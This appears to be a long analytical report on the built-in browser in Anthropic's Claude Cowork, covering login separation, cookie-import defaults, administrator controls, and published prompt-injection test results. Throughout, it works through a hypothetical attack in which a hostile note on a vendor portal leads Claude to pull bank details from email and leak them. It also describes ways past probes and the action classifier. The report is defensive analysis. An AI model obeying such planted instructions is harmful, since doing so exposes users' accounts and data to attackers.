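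Programmers already had browsers like this. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced one in April for Codex, its programming agent, and Anthropic's *Week 28 · July 6–10, 2026* (2026) announced one for Claude Code. OpenAI separated the browsers the same way Anthropic later did in Cowork. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the built-in browser keeps its own data, and people should use a Chrome extension when a task needs their existing logins.

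### Where each part runs

When a Cowork task uses the built-in browser, Claude normally works on Anthropic's servers while the browser runs on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains how they connect.

When a user starts a task, Anthropic creates a temporary, isolated environment on its servers, where Claude plans its steps and runs any code it writes. If Claude needs a web page, it sends a request through a connection run by Anthropic to the desktop app on the user's computer. The built-in browser loads the page there, and Claude receives what it needs to choose the next action. Claude's clicks and typing reach the browser through the same connection. Anthropic deletes the environment when the session ends.

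The desktop app therefore has to be open and online. A user who leaves it running can direct the browser from a phone. If they close it, the session loses the built-in browser, though Claude's other work can continue. In *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* (2026), John Voorhees compares this with ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's rival to Cowork, whose browser runs on OpenAI's servers and doesn't depend on the user's computer.

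Some sessions run entirely through the user's computer. Individual subscribers could choose this until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic moved all their new tasks to its servers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Companies on the Team and Enterprise plans can still have local sessions. The built-in browser is in the desktop app for both local and server sessions.

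### What is kept apart

Anthropic promises that Claude never sees the user's tabs, bookmarks or passwords. The built-in browser also starts without the user's logins, much like a clean Chrome profile, but Anthropic has already set it up.

The user can then add logins by signing in to sites in the built-in browser or by importing cookies, which copies existing logins from their own browser. Claude keeps these logins for later tasks. Anthropic warns that anything the user signs in to there is "available to Claude in future Cowork sessions on that computer".

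The browser stays logged in to websites between sessions, even though the environment on Anthropic's servers disappears after each one. Someone might sign in to a supplier's portal on Monday so that Claude can collect invoices. If they ask Claude on Friday to research a topic on unfamiliar websites, a malicious page could exploit the supplier login. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide for companies, calls the result of a single sign-in "standing access".

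The built-in browser is also on the same computer as the user's files, and Claude can still reach the folders and services the user has connected to Cowork even when the browser is signed out. Anthropic similarly says that the environment on its servers limits where Claude's code runs but not what Claude can read or do.

### What Anthropic has published about the boundary

According to Anthropic, the environment on its servers cannot reach private or internal network addresses, and all its traffic passes through a proxy, an intermediary that allows connections only to permitted destinations and that Claude's code cannot bypass. Anthropic also says the keys to connected services never enter the environment. Its safety guide tells users that the environment cannot reach their home or company network.

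That promise doesn't cover the browser. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, browser traffic comes from the user's machine and appears that way to websites, even when the user directs the task from a phone. An office computer can usually open the company's internal websites, and a home computer can usually open the router's settings page. Anthropic's guides to the built-in browser don't explain whether Claude can open such pages in it.

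Some internal pages have no login and are open to anyone on the company's network, on the assumption that outsiders cannot get in. If the built-in browser can open these pages, keeping the user's logins out of it does nothing to protect them. A company that reads only about the isolated environment could easily assume that Claude has no path to its network.

Anthropic has published much less about how the browser works. Its announcement and help pages don't name the engine, the software that interprets a page's code and draws the page, so a security team can't tell from them how quickly the browser receives fixes for known flaws. They don't explain where the browser stores cookies or whether it encrypts them, which affects how easily malware could copy a login. They also don't describe how the browser isolates web pages from the rest of the desktop app, through which Claude can open the user's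 files, or mention whether it accepts extensions, the source of several attacks on Claude in Chrome.

The built-in browser probably uses Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google bases Chrome, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. *Reverse-Engineering Claude Desktop's Enterprise Configuration*, a blog post by someone who unpacked the desktop app in April 2026, before the built-in browser was released, identifies the app as built with Electron, a framework for making desktop programs on Chromium.

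Anthropic gives slightly more detail about the browser in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Desktop application* says the browser uses a clean profile with none of the user's saved logins or history, and the July announcement called it "sandboxed" without explaining what the sandbox keeps in or out. Cowork's browser may well be the same component, since both are in the same app. Until Anthropic documents the boundary, outsiders have little basis for judging how easily a malicious page could get past it.

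### The extension was not replaced

Some news reports suggested that the new browser had replaced the extension. The Next Web's *Claude now has its own browser* (2026) said in its headline that Claude "no longer needs the Chrome extension". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Quietly Cutting Google Out of the Equation* said readers could "revert" to Claude in Chrome, as if everyone had been switched to the new browser.

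Anthropic made the Claude in Chrome extension generally available on the same day and still offers it. People who already used the extension kept it as their default for web tasks in Cowork. Only people without the extension, or new to using a browser in Cowork, got the built-in browser as their default. 凤凰网's *Cowork内置浏览器上线，网友：总算跟上时代了* (2026), a Chinese report, correctly explained that Anthropic had assigned the two browsers to different kinds of work.

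The Next Web also described the built-in browser as a tool for fetching public information rather than acting as the user. The browser starts that way, but one of Anthropic's examples is collecting invoices from a supplier's portal, which normally requires an account.

Anthropic recommends the built-in browser for work the user wants to hand over, such as gathering research for a report, and Claude in Chrome for work on a page the user already has open, such as a customer database or a document. This advice is about convenience, so a user concerned about risk might instead open an unfamiliar website in the built-in browser, even if they already had it open in Chrome.

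The defaults avoided disrupting people's existing work. If someone relied on Claude to update a customer database through Chrome, switching to the separate browser would have left Claude stuck at a login page. But the defaults also left logins exposed for people who already used the extension with Cowork, unless they found the "Preferred browser" setting and changed it themselves.

### When the preferred browser is unavailable

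Claude uses the preferred browser for web tasks unless the user asks for the other one. If the preferred browser isn't available, Claude tells the user and continues in the other. If the user asked for a browser by name, Claude must ask before switching. Anthropic published this rule on launch day, and it was still in force in late November.

The rule is fairly harmless for someone who prefers Chrome, because Claude moves to a browser with fewer logins and the task may stop at a login page. But if someone chose the built-in browser for safety, Claude could end up working in the browser they wanted to keep it out of.

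Suppose this person still has the extension in their everyday Chrome. They close the desktop app, leave Chrome running and send Claude a task from their phone. The built-in browser is now unavailable, so Claude could tell them that and continue in Chrome, with access to all their logins.

Anthropic's guides conflict on whether this case can occur. According to its guide to the built-in browser, the extension can handle tasks from the web or a phone while the desktop app is closed. But according to its guide to using Cowork on different devices, the app must be open for Claude to use a browser as part of a task. If the second guide is right, closing the app makes both browsers unavailable, and Claude could switch to Chrome only if the built-in browser were unavailable for some other reason.

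The notice protects the user only if they read it in time to stop the task. Someone who has given Claude work so they can do something else may not see the notice until Claude has finished. Scheduled tasks are even riskier, because the user may be asleep when one starts.

A user can make Claude ask before switching browsers by naming the built-in browser in the request. The same should work in the written instructions for a scheduled task. Removing the extension from the everyday browser is safer, because Claude then cannot switch to that browser. Someone who needs both browsers could move the extension to a Chrome profile with only a few logins. The simplest remedy would be a setting that lets an individual user forbid the switch, but the guides don't describe one.

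### The safeguards both browsers share

Anthropic runs the same safeguards in the built-in browser and Chrome, and acknowledges that Claude faces the same prompt injection risks in the built-in browser as any other browser agent. Claude is no better at recognising a malicious page there than in Chrome.

According to the guide to the built-in browser, Claude asks for permission before it acts on a site for the first time. This gives the user a chance to notice that Claude has gone somewhere irrelevant to the task. But the request may not appear every time. Anthropic doesn't include it in the list of shared safeguards in its guide to the Team and Enterprise plans. On the extension's product page, Anthropic presents approving sites one at a time as an alternative to letting Claude work with automatic checks, which suggests that the request depends on the approval mode.

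Anthropic also blocks some sites altogether. It no longer blocks financial sites, which Claude can now use with the user's permission. Harmonic Security warns companies that health portals, payroll systems and password managers' websites are not blocked by default either. Anthropic still strongly advises against using either browser to manage financial accounts or medical information.

The choice of browser matters more now that Anthropic has unblocked financial sites. While banks were blocked, Claude couldn't use a user's bank login even in Chrome, as long as Anthropic had recognised the site as a bank. Now a user in a hurry can approve Claude's request to use the site. In Chrome, this may give Claude access to an account that is already open, but in a built-in browser with no bank login, Claude only gets to the login page.

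The third shared safeguard is the action classifier, which can look at the latest screenshot of the page when it checks an action. In *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans*, Anthropic tells administrators that it can keep a copy of that screenshot in its record of the check. The 5 October version of the guide did not include this information. Anthropic had added it by late November, but these dates don't show when it began keeping the copies.

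The administrators' guide doesn't give a time limit for keeping these screenshots, and the user guide to the built-in browser doesn't mention them. A screenshot of a public web page would reveal little apart from the user's interests, but one of a payroll system could show the salaries of people who have never used Claude. Staying signed out of such a system in the built-in browser also keeps its contents out of the screenshots, as long as Claude works in that browser.

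### What administrators can control

Companies on the Team and Enterprise plans can allow either browser, both or neither. Anthropic initially left the built-in browser off for Enterprise customers until an administrator turned it on, although The Next Web reported that it was on by default. According to Harmonic Security, Anthropic turned both browsers on by default for Enterprise customers on 10 September 2026, except where a company had already disabled them.

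| Type of organisation | Built-in browser | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Team plan | On | On |
| Enterprise plan | Off at launch; on since 10 September unless disabled | Off at launch; on since 10 September unless disabled |
| Organisation that has enabled HIPAA | Off until an owner turns it on | Off until an owner turns it on |

HIPAA is the US law that protects the privacy of health records. If an owner turns on Claude in Chrome in an organisation with a HIPAA configuration, the extension cannot open any site until the owner allows particular sites or changes the default policy. Anthropic also excludes the extension from its Business Associate Agreement, the contract under which it handles health data for a customer. Under a stricter HIPAA configuration, for sessions on the user's own computer, the built-in browser cannot be turned on.

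A company can enforce the separation by allowing the built-in browser and turning off the Claude in Chrome extension. Staff then cannot choose the extension, and Claude cannot fall back to it. On Enterprise plans, administrators can instead limit the extension to people in certain roles, such as a sales team that needs to use Claude in its customer database.

For a company that had kept the extension off, however, the built-in browser added a risk, because it let Claude act on websites when it previously couldn't. Harmonic Security calls it "a second browsing surface that needs no extension" and recommends that most companies turn off both browsers or restrict them to five or ten trusted sites.

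In early October, the switch for the built-in browser did not affect the browser in Claude Code, so a company could turn off one and keep the other in the same app. By late November, turning off the switch also limited Claude Code's browser to websites running on the programmer's own computer, provided the desktop app was up to date.

Administrators can also list the sites that Claude may or may not use. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* explains that one list governs both browsers. The list restricts only Claude, so an employee can still open a blocked page in the built-in browser, but Claude's tools are disabled there.

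A single list saves work and stops Claude from using the built-in browser to open a site that the company has blocked in Chrome. But a company might reasonably want Claude to read the open web only in the built-in browser, and to use Chrome only for a few internal systems where staff are already signed in. A single list doesn't permit this, because any site allowed in one browser is allowed in the other.

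None of these settings applies when an employee switches to a personal Claude account on the same computer. Harmonic Security notes that Enterprise customers can block personal accounts on the company network, but Team customers cannot.

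## What separation changes when a page carries hostile instructions

Suppose a user asks Claude to collect this month's invoices from a vendor portal. The vendor lets subcontractors attach notes to invoices, and an attacker who has broken into a subcontractor's account has written one for Claude. According to the note, the portal will release the invoices only after Claude searches the user's email for bank details and enters them in a form on another website.

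This attack can work only if Claude believes the note and can open the email. Anthropic's automatic defences mainly make Claude less likely to act on the note, and they are the same in both browsers. The choice of browser mainly affects whether Claude can open the email.

### The defences Claude brings to either browser

The first defence is training. Anthropic keeps a library of attacks found by its own automated attackers, outside security testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and detectors. Claude has probably seen many texts that pretend to set a condition for finishing a task, so it may recognise this one and carry on collecting invoices. It is less likely to recognise a new trick.

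Probes provide a second check. When Claude asks the browser to read a web page, the page comes back as a tool result, and a probe scans that result before Claude acts on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes probes as lightweight detectors trained on the model's internal representations. They therefore examine how the model is processing the text, much like the classifiers Ye and colleagues used to find out which speaker a model attributed text to. If a probe flags the note, Claude gets a warning to treat the page with suspicion and check with the user if necessary, but Claude still has to decide what to do.

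The action classifier comes last and compares each step with the user's original request. Opening webmail has little to do with collecting invoices, so the classifier should block it even if the note has fooled Claude. Anthropic says that after a block, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

A harmful step is harder to catch when it resembles the task. The note could instead link to a "corrected" invoice with the attacker's bank details on it. Downloading that file is what the user asked for, and the user might later pay the attacker. A separate browser wouldn't help, because this attack doesn't need access to any other account.

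Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently, since the probes check what comes in and the classifier checks what goes out. This works well if they miss different attacks, but an instruction written as an ordinary step in the task could get past both because it doesn't look suspicious or out of place.

Users can also switch the classifier off by choosing the "Skip all approvals" mode. Anthropic's safety guide warns that nothing checks Claude's actions in this mode, although Claude still asks before permanently deleting files. Anthropic's guide to the built-in browser says every action gets a safety check and doesn't mention this exception. Claude's training and the probes, which Cowork always runs, remain in place.

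### What the August 2026 tests measured

By August 2026, no attack in Anthropic's older browser test succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5 in Cowork, even without the probes and classifier.

The harder test that replaced it uses attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Without added safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8 percent against Opus 5. Anthropic reports that with probes and the action classifier, none succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3 percent succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

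Like the November 2025 figures, these percentages leave out attacks that Claude never saw. If Claude downloads the invoices from a list without opening the one with the note, the attack isn't counted. Suppose attackers plant notes in 1,000 invoice tasks, and Claude reads the note in 500 of them and obeys it in 19. The attack success rate is 3.8 percent, but Claude obeyed the note in only 1.9 percent of all the tasks.

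Opus 4.5 obeyed the largest share of the attacks it saw, 17.6 percent, but it saw fewer than the newer models did because of the way it worked through the tasks. Its users would therefore have been somewhat safer than that figure suggests. These results don't measure how often Claude will meet an attack in ordinary work, which depends on how many people plant them and where.

### Browser results from May to July

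The system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 give more detail about what is probably the same test, since its result for Opus 5 is almost identical. The test has 129 web environments, with ten attack attempts in each, and a program checks whether each attack succeeded. For the May results, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model viewed. By July, it was choosing environments where the model always viewed them.

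The table gives results with extended thinking. An environment counts as broken if at least one of the ten attempts succeeded. Results for the first four models are from May, with the safeguards of that time. The last three models were safeguarded by both probes and the action classifier. Opus 4.8 has results from both months.

| Model | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Environments broken, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards |
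|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 76.0% | 23.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 78.3% | 4.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% in May, 0.08% in July |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 14.0% | 2.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 55.0% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 7.0% | 0% |

A newer, more capable model can be easier to fool. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded about five times as often against Mythos 5 as against its predecessor, Mythos Preview. With the safeguards, no attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded, so a Cowork user with that model would depend heavily on them.

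Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. Without added safeguards, 3.7 percent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments (8.5 percent). Each time Claude returns to the vendor portal for invoices, a hostile note there has another chance to work.

### How far to trust a zero

A result of zero means no successes in 1,290 attempts, ten in each of 129 environments. The July figure of 0.08 percent for Opus 4.8 is a single success. A common statistical rule is that after no successes in *n* independent attempts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 0.23 percent. Attempts in the same environment are not really independent, so it is safer to count environments. With *n* as 129, attacks might still succeed in up to about 2.3 percent of similar environments.

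That calculation covers only attacks like the ones in the test. The red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried the same attacks on other models. Anthropic acknowledges that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to those models. Real attackers can look for such weaknesses.

Safeguards can quickly become less effective. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that new safeguards cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 percent. On the harder test, the strongest safeguards from that month cut it only from 17.6 to 16.7 percent. The two tests' settings differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. Most likely, the probes had learned to detect the older attacks and missed the newer ones. The 2026 safeguards could lose much of their value in the same way.

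In May, Anthropic also let people attack its models directly in a one-week contest run by Gray Swan, with prizes and 12 scenarios, four of them in browsers. The contestants didn't know which models they were attacking, and the Claude models ran without the probes and other product safeguards. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 and better than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was still setting up a similar contest for Opus 5 when it released that model in July, so the zero for Opus 5 came from attacks written for an older model.

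### Models released since August

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports that the model matched or improved on Fable 5 in every injection test, including the browser test. The browser test still used the attacks developed against Opus 4.7. When a request to Fable 5.1 triggers a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content, Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Anthropic counted answers from both models because users get both.

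The same document has another example of new attacks raising a model's failure rate. Gray Swan's benchmark covers coding, tool use and control of a whole computer, but not browser use. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 percent chance of success against Opus 5. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the figure had risen to 4.8 percent. Anthropic had also changed the test setup, so the new attacks may not account for the whole rise. The figure for Fable 5.1 was 1.0 percent.

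Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, and its *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results on every injection test. But according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), Opus 5.5 got better at resisting instructions in web pages and worse at resisting those in text that users paste into the conversation.

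A user who finds the vendor's note confusing could run into this weakness by pasting it into the conversation and asking Claude what to do. The attacker's words would then arrive as part of the user's message, and it would make no difference which browser, if any, opened the portal.

In October Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this model also improved at resisting such instructions. The improvement is useful for browsing because people may well choose a fast model for a dull job like collecting invoices.

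### The same chance of success, but less to reach

No published test appears to compare the two browsers. Anthropic ran its July test in Cowork before it released the built-in browser in August. At the release, it referred readers to its post about Claude in Chrome for a description of the safeguards and didn't publish separate results.

There is little reason to expect Claude to obey the vendor's note less often in the built-in browser, because the model and the safeguards are the same. Separation could have small indirect effects. Claude will see fewer messages from strangers in a browser without the user's webmail. But people use the built-in browser for tasks they want to hand over, so they may be less likely to notice when something goes wrong.

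A good comparison would measure how often Claude obeys hostile instructions separately from how much harm follows. Anthropic's test program checks whether an attack achieved its aim. An attack meant to get something from the user's email will fail in a signed-out browser even if Claude tries to carry it out. The built-in browser would then have a lower attack success rate even though Claude was just as easily fooled.

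What happens to the invoice task depends on which logins the browser has.

In the user's own Chrome, Claude opens the portal already logged in and reads the note. If it follows the note's instructions and the classifier doesn't stop it, it can open the user's webmail in another tab, find the bank details and enter them in the attacker's form.

In a fresh built-in browser, Claude can't get past the portal's login page, so it can't collect the invoices, but it also never sees the note. If the attacker had put the note on the public login page instead, Claude might still obey it, but the webmail site would require a password.

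For this job, the user can sign in only to the portal in the built-in browser. Claude might believe the note it reads there, but it can't open the webmail. The attacker could still get Claude to misuse the portal account, perhaps by changing a delivery address or ordering goods. This protection assumes that the portal has its own password. If the user signs in through the company's single sign-on, Claude may be able to reach other company systems too.

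Importing cookies can undo most of the separation. If the user copies over the logins for the portal, webmail and single sign-on, Claude can carry out the original attack just as it could in Chrome.

The table shows what Claude could reach in each case if it obeyed the note, assuming the user has connected some services and folders to Cowork.

| Within Claude's reach | User's own Chrome | Built-in browser, no logins | Built-in browser, portal login only | Built-in browser, imported logins |
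|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portal account | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Webmail | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Company systems behind single sign-on | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Other accounts open in Chrome | Yes | No | No | Only those imported |
| Connected services and folders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier material in the conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public websites that can receive data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

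An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers of accounts, shows how much the logins could matter. Suppose Claude reads hostile notes in 1,000 invoice tasks and obeys 0.3 percent of them, the highest rate in the August test with full safeguards. Three attacks then succeed, whichever browser Claude uses. If the user's Chrome is logged in to 40 accounts, those attacks expose accounts 120 times in total. With 15 imported logins the total is 45, and with only the portal login it is 3.

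To cut the Chrome total to 3 by detection alone, Anthropic would have to reduce the attack success rate from 0.3 percent to 0.0075 percent, or about one attack in 13,000. Stricter detection can also cause more false alarms. In Anthropic's coding tests, Opus 4.8 with safeguards was slightly easier to attack than Opus 4.7. Anthropic accepted this partly because it thought the newer model was better at balancing the need to catch attacks with the need to avoid flagging harmless text. Removing logins causes no false alarms, but it stops Claude from using those accounts for legitimate work.

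Separation also helps if attackers improve. If they found a technique that worked 16.7 percent of the time, there would be 167 successful attacks instead of three. Those attacks would expose accounts 6,680 times in Chrome and 167 times in the browser with only the portal login, so Chrome would still have 40 times as many exposures.

Accounts are not equally valuable, so simply counting them can mislead. An attacker with access to someone's email can often reset the passwords of their other accounts, and a company login may give access to dozens of systems. Keeping these two out of the built-in browser may therefore protect the user more than keeping out thirty shopping accounts.

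### Connectors and folders stay within reach

In Cowork, Claude can also reach the user's data without the browser. Suppose the user also wants Claude to check each invoice against the original order, and has connected a folder of accounting records and the email account where orders arrive. If the vendor's note contains instructions to get bank details from the email, Claude can search the inbox through the connector. The attack can therefore succeed even if the built-in browser has no email login.

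Choosing Chrome instead doesn't avoid this problem, because Anthropic gave its side panel the same connectors, and the browser's logins usually come on top.

Connectors have one safety advantage over logins, because reading and acting can have separate permissions. Harmonic Security reports that on Team and Enterprise plans, Claude by default needs fresh approval in each task before it uses a connector tool that can change something. An administrator can also block individual tools, such as the one that sends email. A webmail login doesn't separate reading from acting, since Claude can click "Send" on the same site where it reads messages. An email connector with sending blocked therefore protects the user's colleagues from fake messages in the user's name. It doesn't keep the inbox private, because Claude can read a message through the connector and enter its contents in a web form.

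Claude can similarly read and write only in folders that the user has connected, and certain files, such as the keys for logging in to other computers, stay off-limits. It can still read a bank statement in a connected folder, and read access is enough for a leak. Anthropic suggests giving Claude a dedicated working folder, which in this case could hold only the orders.

If Claude has already read the orders in the current session, their contents are part of the conversation, and whoever wrote the note can ask for them without Claude needing to open anything. Disconnecting the folder at that point wouldn't remove what Claude has read.

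The more a user connects to Cowork, the less they gain, proportionally, from separating the browser. Suppose the user has connected five services and folders, and each counts as one more account. Three successful attacks would then produce 135 account exposures in Chrome and 18 in the built-in browser with only the portal login. Chrome's total is 7.5 times as high, down from 40 times in the earlier calculation. A built-in browser with no logins would still have 15 exposures.

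### A signed-out browser can still send data

Claude doesn't need to be logged in anywhere to send data to an attacker. It can fill in a public form, or open a web address with the data added to the end. Companies can limit which addresses Claude's isolated environment may connect to, but Anthropic says these limits don't apply to Claude in Chrome or to Claude's separate tools for searching the web and fetching pages. The limits probably don't cover the built-in browser either, since it loads pages on the user's own computer.

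The page-fetching tool can open only search results and addresses the user has shared, which makes it harder for a hostile page to send Claude to an address containing stolen data. Anthropic's guides don't describe a similar limit for either browser. When Claude only has to read a public page, fetching it is probably safer than opening it in a browser, even one with no logins.

In the browser, the action classifier is the main obstacle to a leak. It has a good chance of stopping Claude from entering bank details on a website unrelated to the vendor, and a company's list of permitted sites may stop this too. But the attacker could have Claude post the details as a reply to the note on the invoice, then read them through the subcontractor's account. The company has to permit the portal for Claude to collect invoices there, and the classifier might treat replying to a supplier's question as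 part of the job.

The hostile text can also leave the browser. If the attacker puts it inside an invoice file, Claude may save that file to the accounting folder. Weeks later, the user might start a session connected to their email and other services and ask Claude to summarise the year's spending. Claude would then read the attacker's instructions from a local file. The probes should scan the file as well, but the separate browser would no longer limit what Claude can access.

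Scheduled tasks make this kind of attack more dangerous because they run repeatedly with nobody watching. If Claude collects the invoices automatically every month, a note that fails the first time may work later. Harmonic Security warns that a poisoned source can trigger the same attack silently and repeatedly, and recommends that companies restrict scheduled tasks to reading.

A cautious user could split the work into two sessions. In the first, Claude collects the invoices using a built-in browser logged in only to the portal, with the email connector disconnected and an empty folder for the downloads. A hostile note on the portal would then give an attacker almost nothing to steal. The user looks through the files and starts a second session to compare them with the orders. That session would still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in an invoice, so the user should connect only what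 the comparison needs.

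## August to November 2026: tasks that need a login

Much of the office work that Anthropic advertises for the built-in browser requires an account. Dashboards and vendor portals, for example, usually show only a login page until someone signs in. The user can sign in to the site inside the built-in browser or import cookies from a browser they already use. Either method gives Claude access to the account and makes the built-in browser less separate from the user's own logins.

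### Signing in by hand and importing cookies

To sign in by hand, the user opens the site in the side panel and types a username and password, plus a one-time code if the site requires one. The site then stores a session cookie in the built-in browser, and Claude can do whatever the account allows on that site. Claude gets no access to other sites unless the user signed in through a single sign-on provider.

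Anthropic's guide to the built-in browser doesn't explain whether Claude stops looking at the page while the user types. Most sites display passwords as dots, so a screenshot wouldn't reveal them, but Claude can also read a page's contents in other ways.

Importing takes less effort. When the built-in browser first opens, it offers an "Import cookies" button. The user chooses a browser to copy from, selects sites from a list and confirms, and the desktop app copies the cookies for those sites. The sites don't ask for a password or a one-time code, because the user already passed those checks in the original browser. According to Anthropic's guide for administrators, the import covers "cookies and site data", so it may also copy other data that sites store in the browser.

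A user who signs in by hand can choose which account Claude gets, such as a second account with fewer permissions. An import gives Claude whichever account the user already uses, with all its permissions.

An imported login is also a copy of an existing session. The site's server receives the same identifier from both browsers and may not be able to tell them apart. The site's list of active devices may show only one entry, and logging out in Chrome will often log Claude out too. A login made by hand has its own session, which the user can usually end without affecting Chrome.

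Typing a password also requires more thought than importing logins. Someone who types a password has to decide that Claude needs that site, while someone who imports can copy dozens of logins in a few clicks, including some they had forgotten.

### Logins build up over time

Because Claude keeps both kinds of login for later Cowork sessions, people don't have to sign in again for every task, but the built-in browser becomes less separate as they use it.

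Suppose a user signs in to an analytics dashboard in September, a travel-booking site in October and the company's expenses system in November, each for a task that needs it. In December, the user asks Claude to compare hotels, and one of the pages it opens is hostile. That page could try to use all three logins, although nobody decided that hotel research should have access to the expenses system.

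eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* (2026) calls the built-in browser "disposable", though the article also warns that its logins persist. A disposable browser would forget its logins at the end of each task.

On 16 September 2026 Anthropic began making everything in Cowork available from any conversation with Claude, starting with Pro and Max subscribers. Someone who asks what seems like a quick question may therefore start a session that can use the built-in browser and every login saved in it.

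Users can remove logins by clearing the browser's data or, on most sites, by logging out. But Anthropic's guide to the built-in browser doesn't explain how to clear the data or see which sites are still logged in, and it doesn't mention an option to forget logins automatically. Claude Code's browser, in the same desktop app, has such an option, which lets users choose whether to keep cookies after they quit the app.

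Sites also end sessions themselves, but some let them last for weeks. A user who never clears the browser's data relies on each site's time limit to end the session.

### Anthropic changed which logins it selects

When Anthropic released the built-in browser, it left the riskiest logins out of imports by default. Anthropic said in its announcement on 26 August that it would exclude banking, email and single sign-on sites "unless you choose to include them". These sites appeared in the import list with their boxes unchecked, according to that day's version of the help page.

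By 25 November Anthropic had reversed this default. Every site in the list now starts selected, and the user has to deselect the ones they don't want. Anthropic labels banking, email and sign-in provider sites and puts them at the top.

The help page still had the original rule on 31 August, when eWeek also reported it, so Anthropic changed the page between then and 25 November. The app may have changed slightly earlier or later.

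Anthropic's guide for administrators is weak evidence for a later date. On 25 October the guide, last updated on 5 October, contained nothing about controlling cookie import. A month later it had a section on the subject. If Anthropic revised the whole import feature at once, the default changed during that month, but Anthropic could have changed the default separately.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reason. Its release notes up to 12 November don't cover the change, but they don't cover the launch of the built-in browser either, so the omission means little.

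The original default may have left too many tasks unfinished. If someone imported a company system's cookie without the single sign-on login, Claude would face a login page again as soon as that system's session expired. Anthropic may also have thought that labels at the top of the list would make people consider the risky sites, which they could previously ignore.

The labels help people who read the list, but the new default is worse for people who click straight through. In August, clicking through kept their email, bank and company logins out of the built-in browser, but by late November it copied all three. Anthropic could have added the labels and still left those boxes unchecked.

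The August default also had gaps. If a user's list had 40 sites, including one bank, one email service and one single sign-on provider, clicking through would have copied the other 37 logins. These could have included a health portal or a payroll system with its own password, because Anthropic's three categories don't cover either.

Press reports from the launch are now misleading on this point. The Next Web (2026) reported that Claude's browser could not access email or bank logins unless the user entered them manually. A reader who remembers that may click through the import list without checking it.

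### Why email and single sign-on matter most

Even with only three sites out of 40, an email or single sign-on login can give access to accounts whose cookies the user never imported.

Most sites let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. A hostile page could try to get Claude to request a password reset from an online shop, open the link in the user's webmail and set a password chosen by the attacker. Leaving the shop out of the import would not prevent this, because the attack doesn't need the shop's cookie.

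Some sites also email the one-time codes meant to protect an account if someone steals its password. Brave's attack on Comet obtained codes from such emails.

Claude's safeguards make this attack harder. It takes several steps unrelated to the user's task, so the action classifier has several chances to stop it. Anthropic also prohibits Claude from entering sensitive data. A shop that requires a code from an app on the user's phone could stop the attack even if Claude cooperated.

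With single sign-on, the attacker needs fewer steps, because Claude may only have to open a system's address to get in. A user who deselects the payroll system in the import list but leaves the company's sign-in provider selected has probably still given Claude access to payroll.

One account often holds a user's email and files and also signs them in to other services. A Google login opens Gmail and Google Drive, and can also open sites where the user normally clicks "Sign in with Google". A company's Microsoft login can open the user's email, files and many internal systems.

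A copied bank login may be less useful to an attacker than a copied email login. Banks usually end a session after brief inactivity, so the cookie may have expired before Claude opens the site, while email services tend to keep people logged in much longer. Many banks also ask for another confirmation before a payment to someone new.

### What companies can control

On Team and Enterprise plans, staff can import cookies unless their company turns the feature off. In organisations that have enabled HIPAA, import stays off until an owner turns it on.

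When a company turns import off, the option disappears and the desktop app blocks imports. The change can take up to an hour to reach an app that is already running. Companies can see changes to the setting through Anthropic's Compliance API, which supplies data to security and compliance software. The changes don't appear as their own event in the audit log export. The administrators' guide doesn't describe any record of which logins an employee has imported.

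Anthropic documented this control late. It turned the built-in browser on by default for most Enterprise customers on 10 September, but as of 25 October its guide still didn't mention a way to block imports. For about two months after the launch, a company that followed the guide could prevent imports only by turning off the whole browser.

Turning import off doesn't remove cookies that staff have already copied. Those remain until they expire or the user clears the browser's data. If a company finds out in December that employees imported their email logins in October, it can ask them to clear their data, but it has to rely on them to do it.

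A company could also end the sessions on its own email system and sign-in provider. The copied cookies for those services would then stop working in every browser. But staff would have to log in again everywhere, and copied cookies for sites with separate sessions, such as a supplier's portal, would still work.

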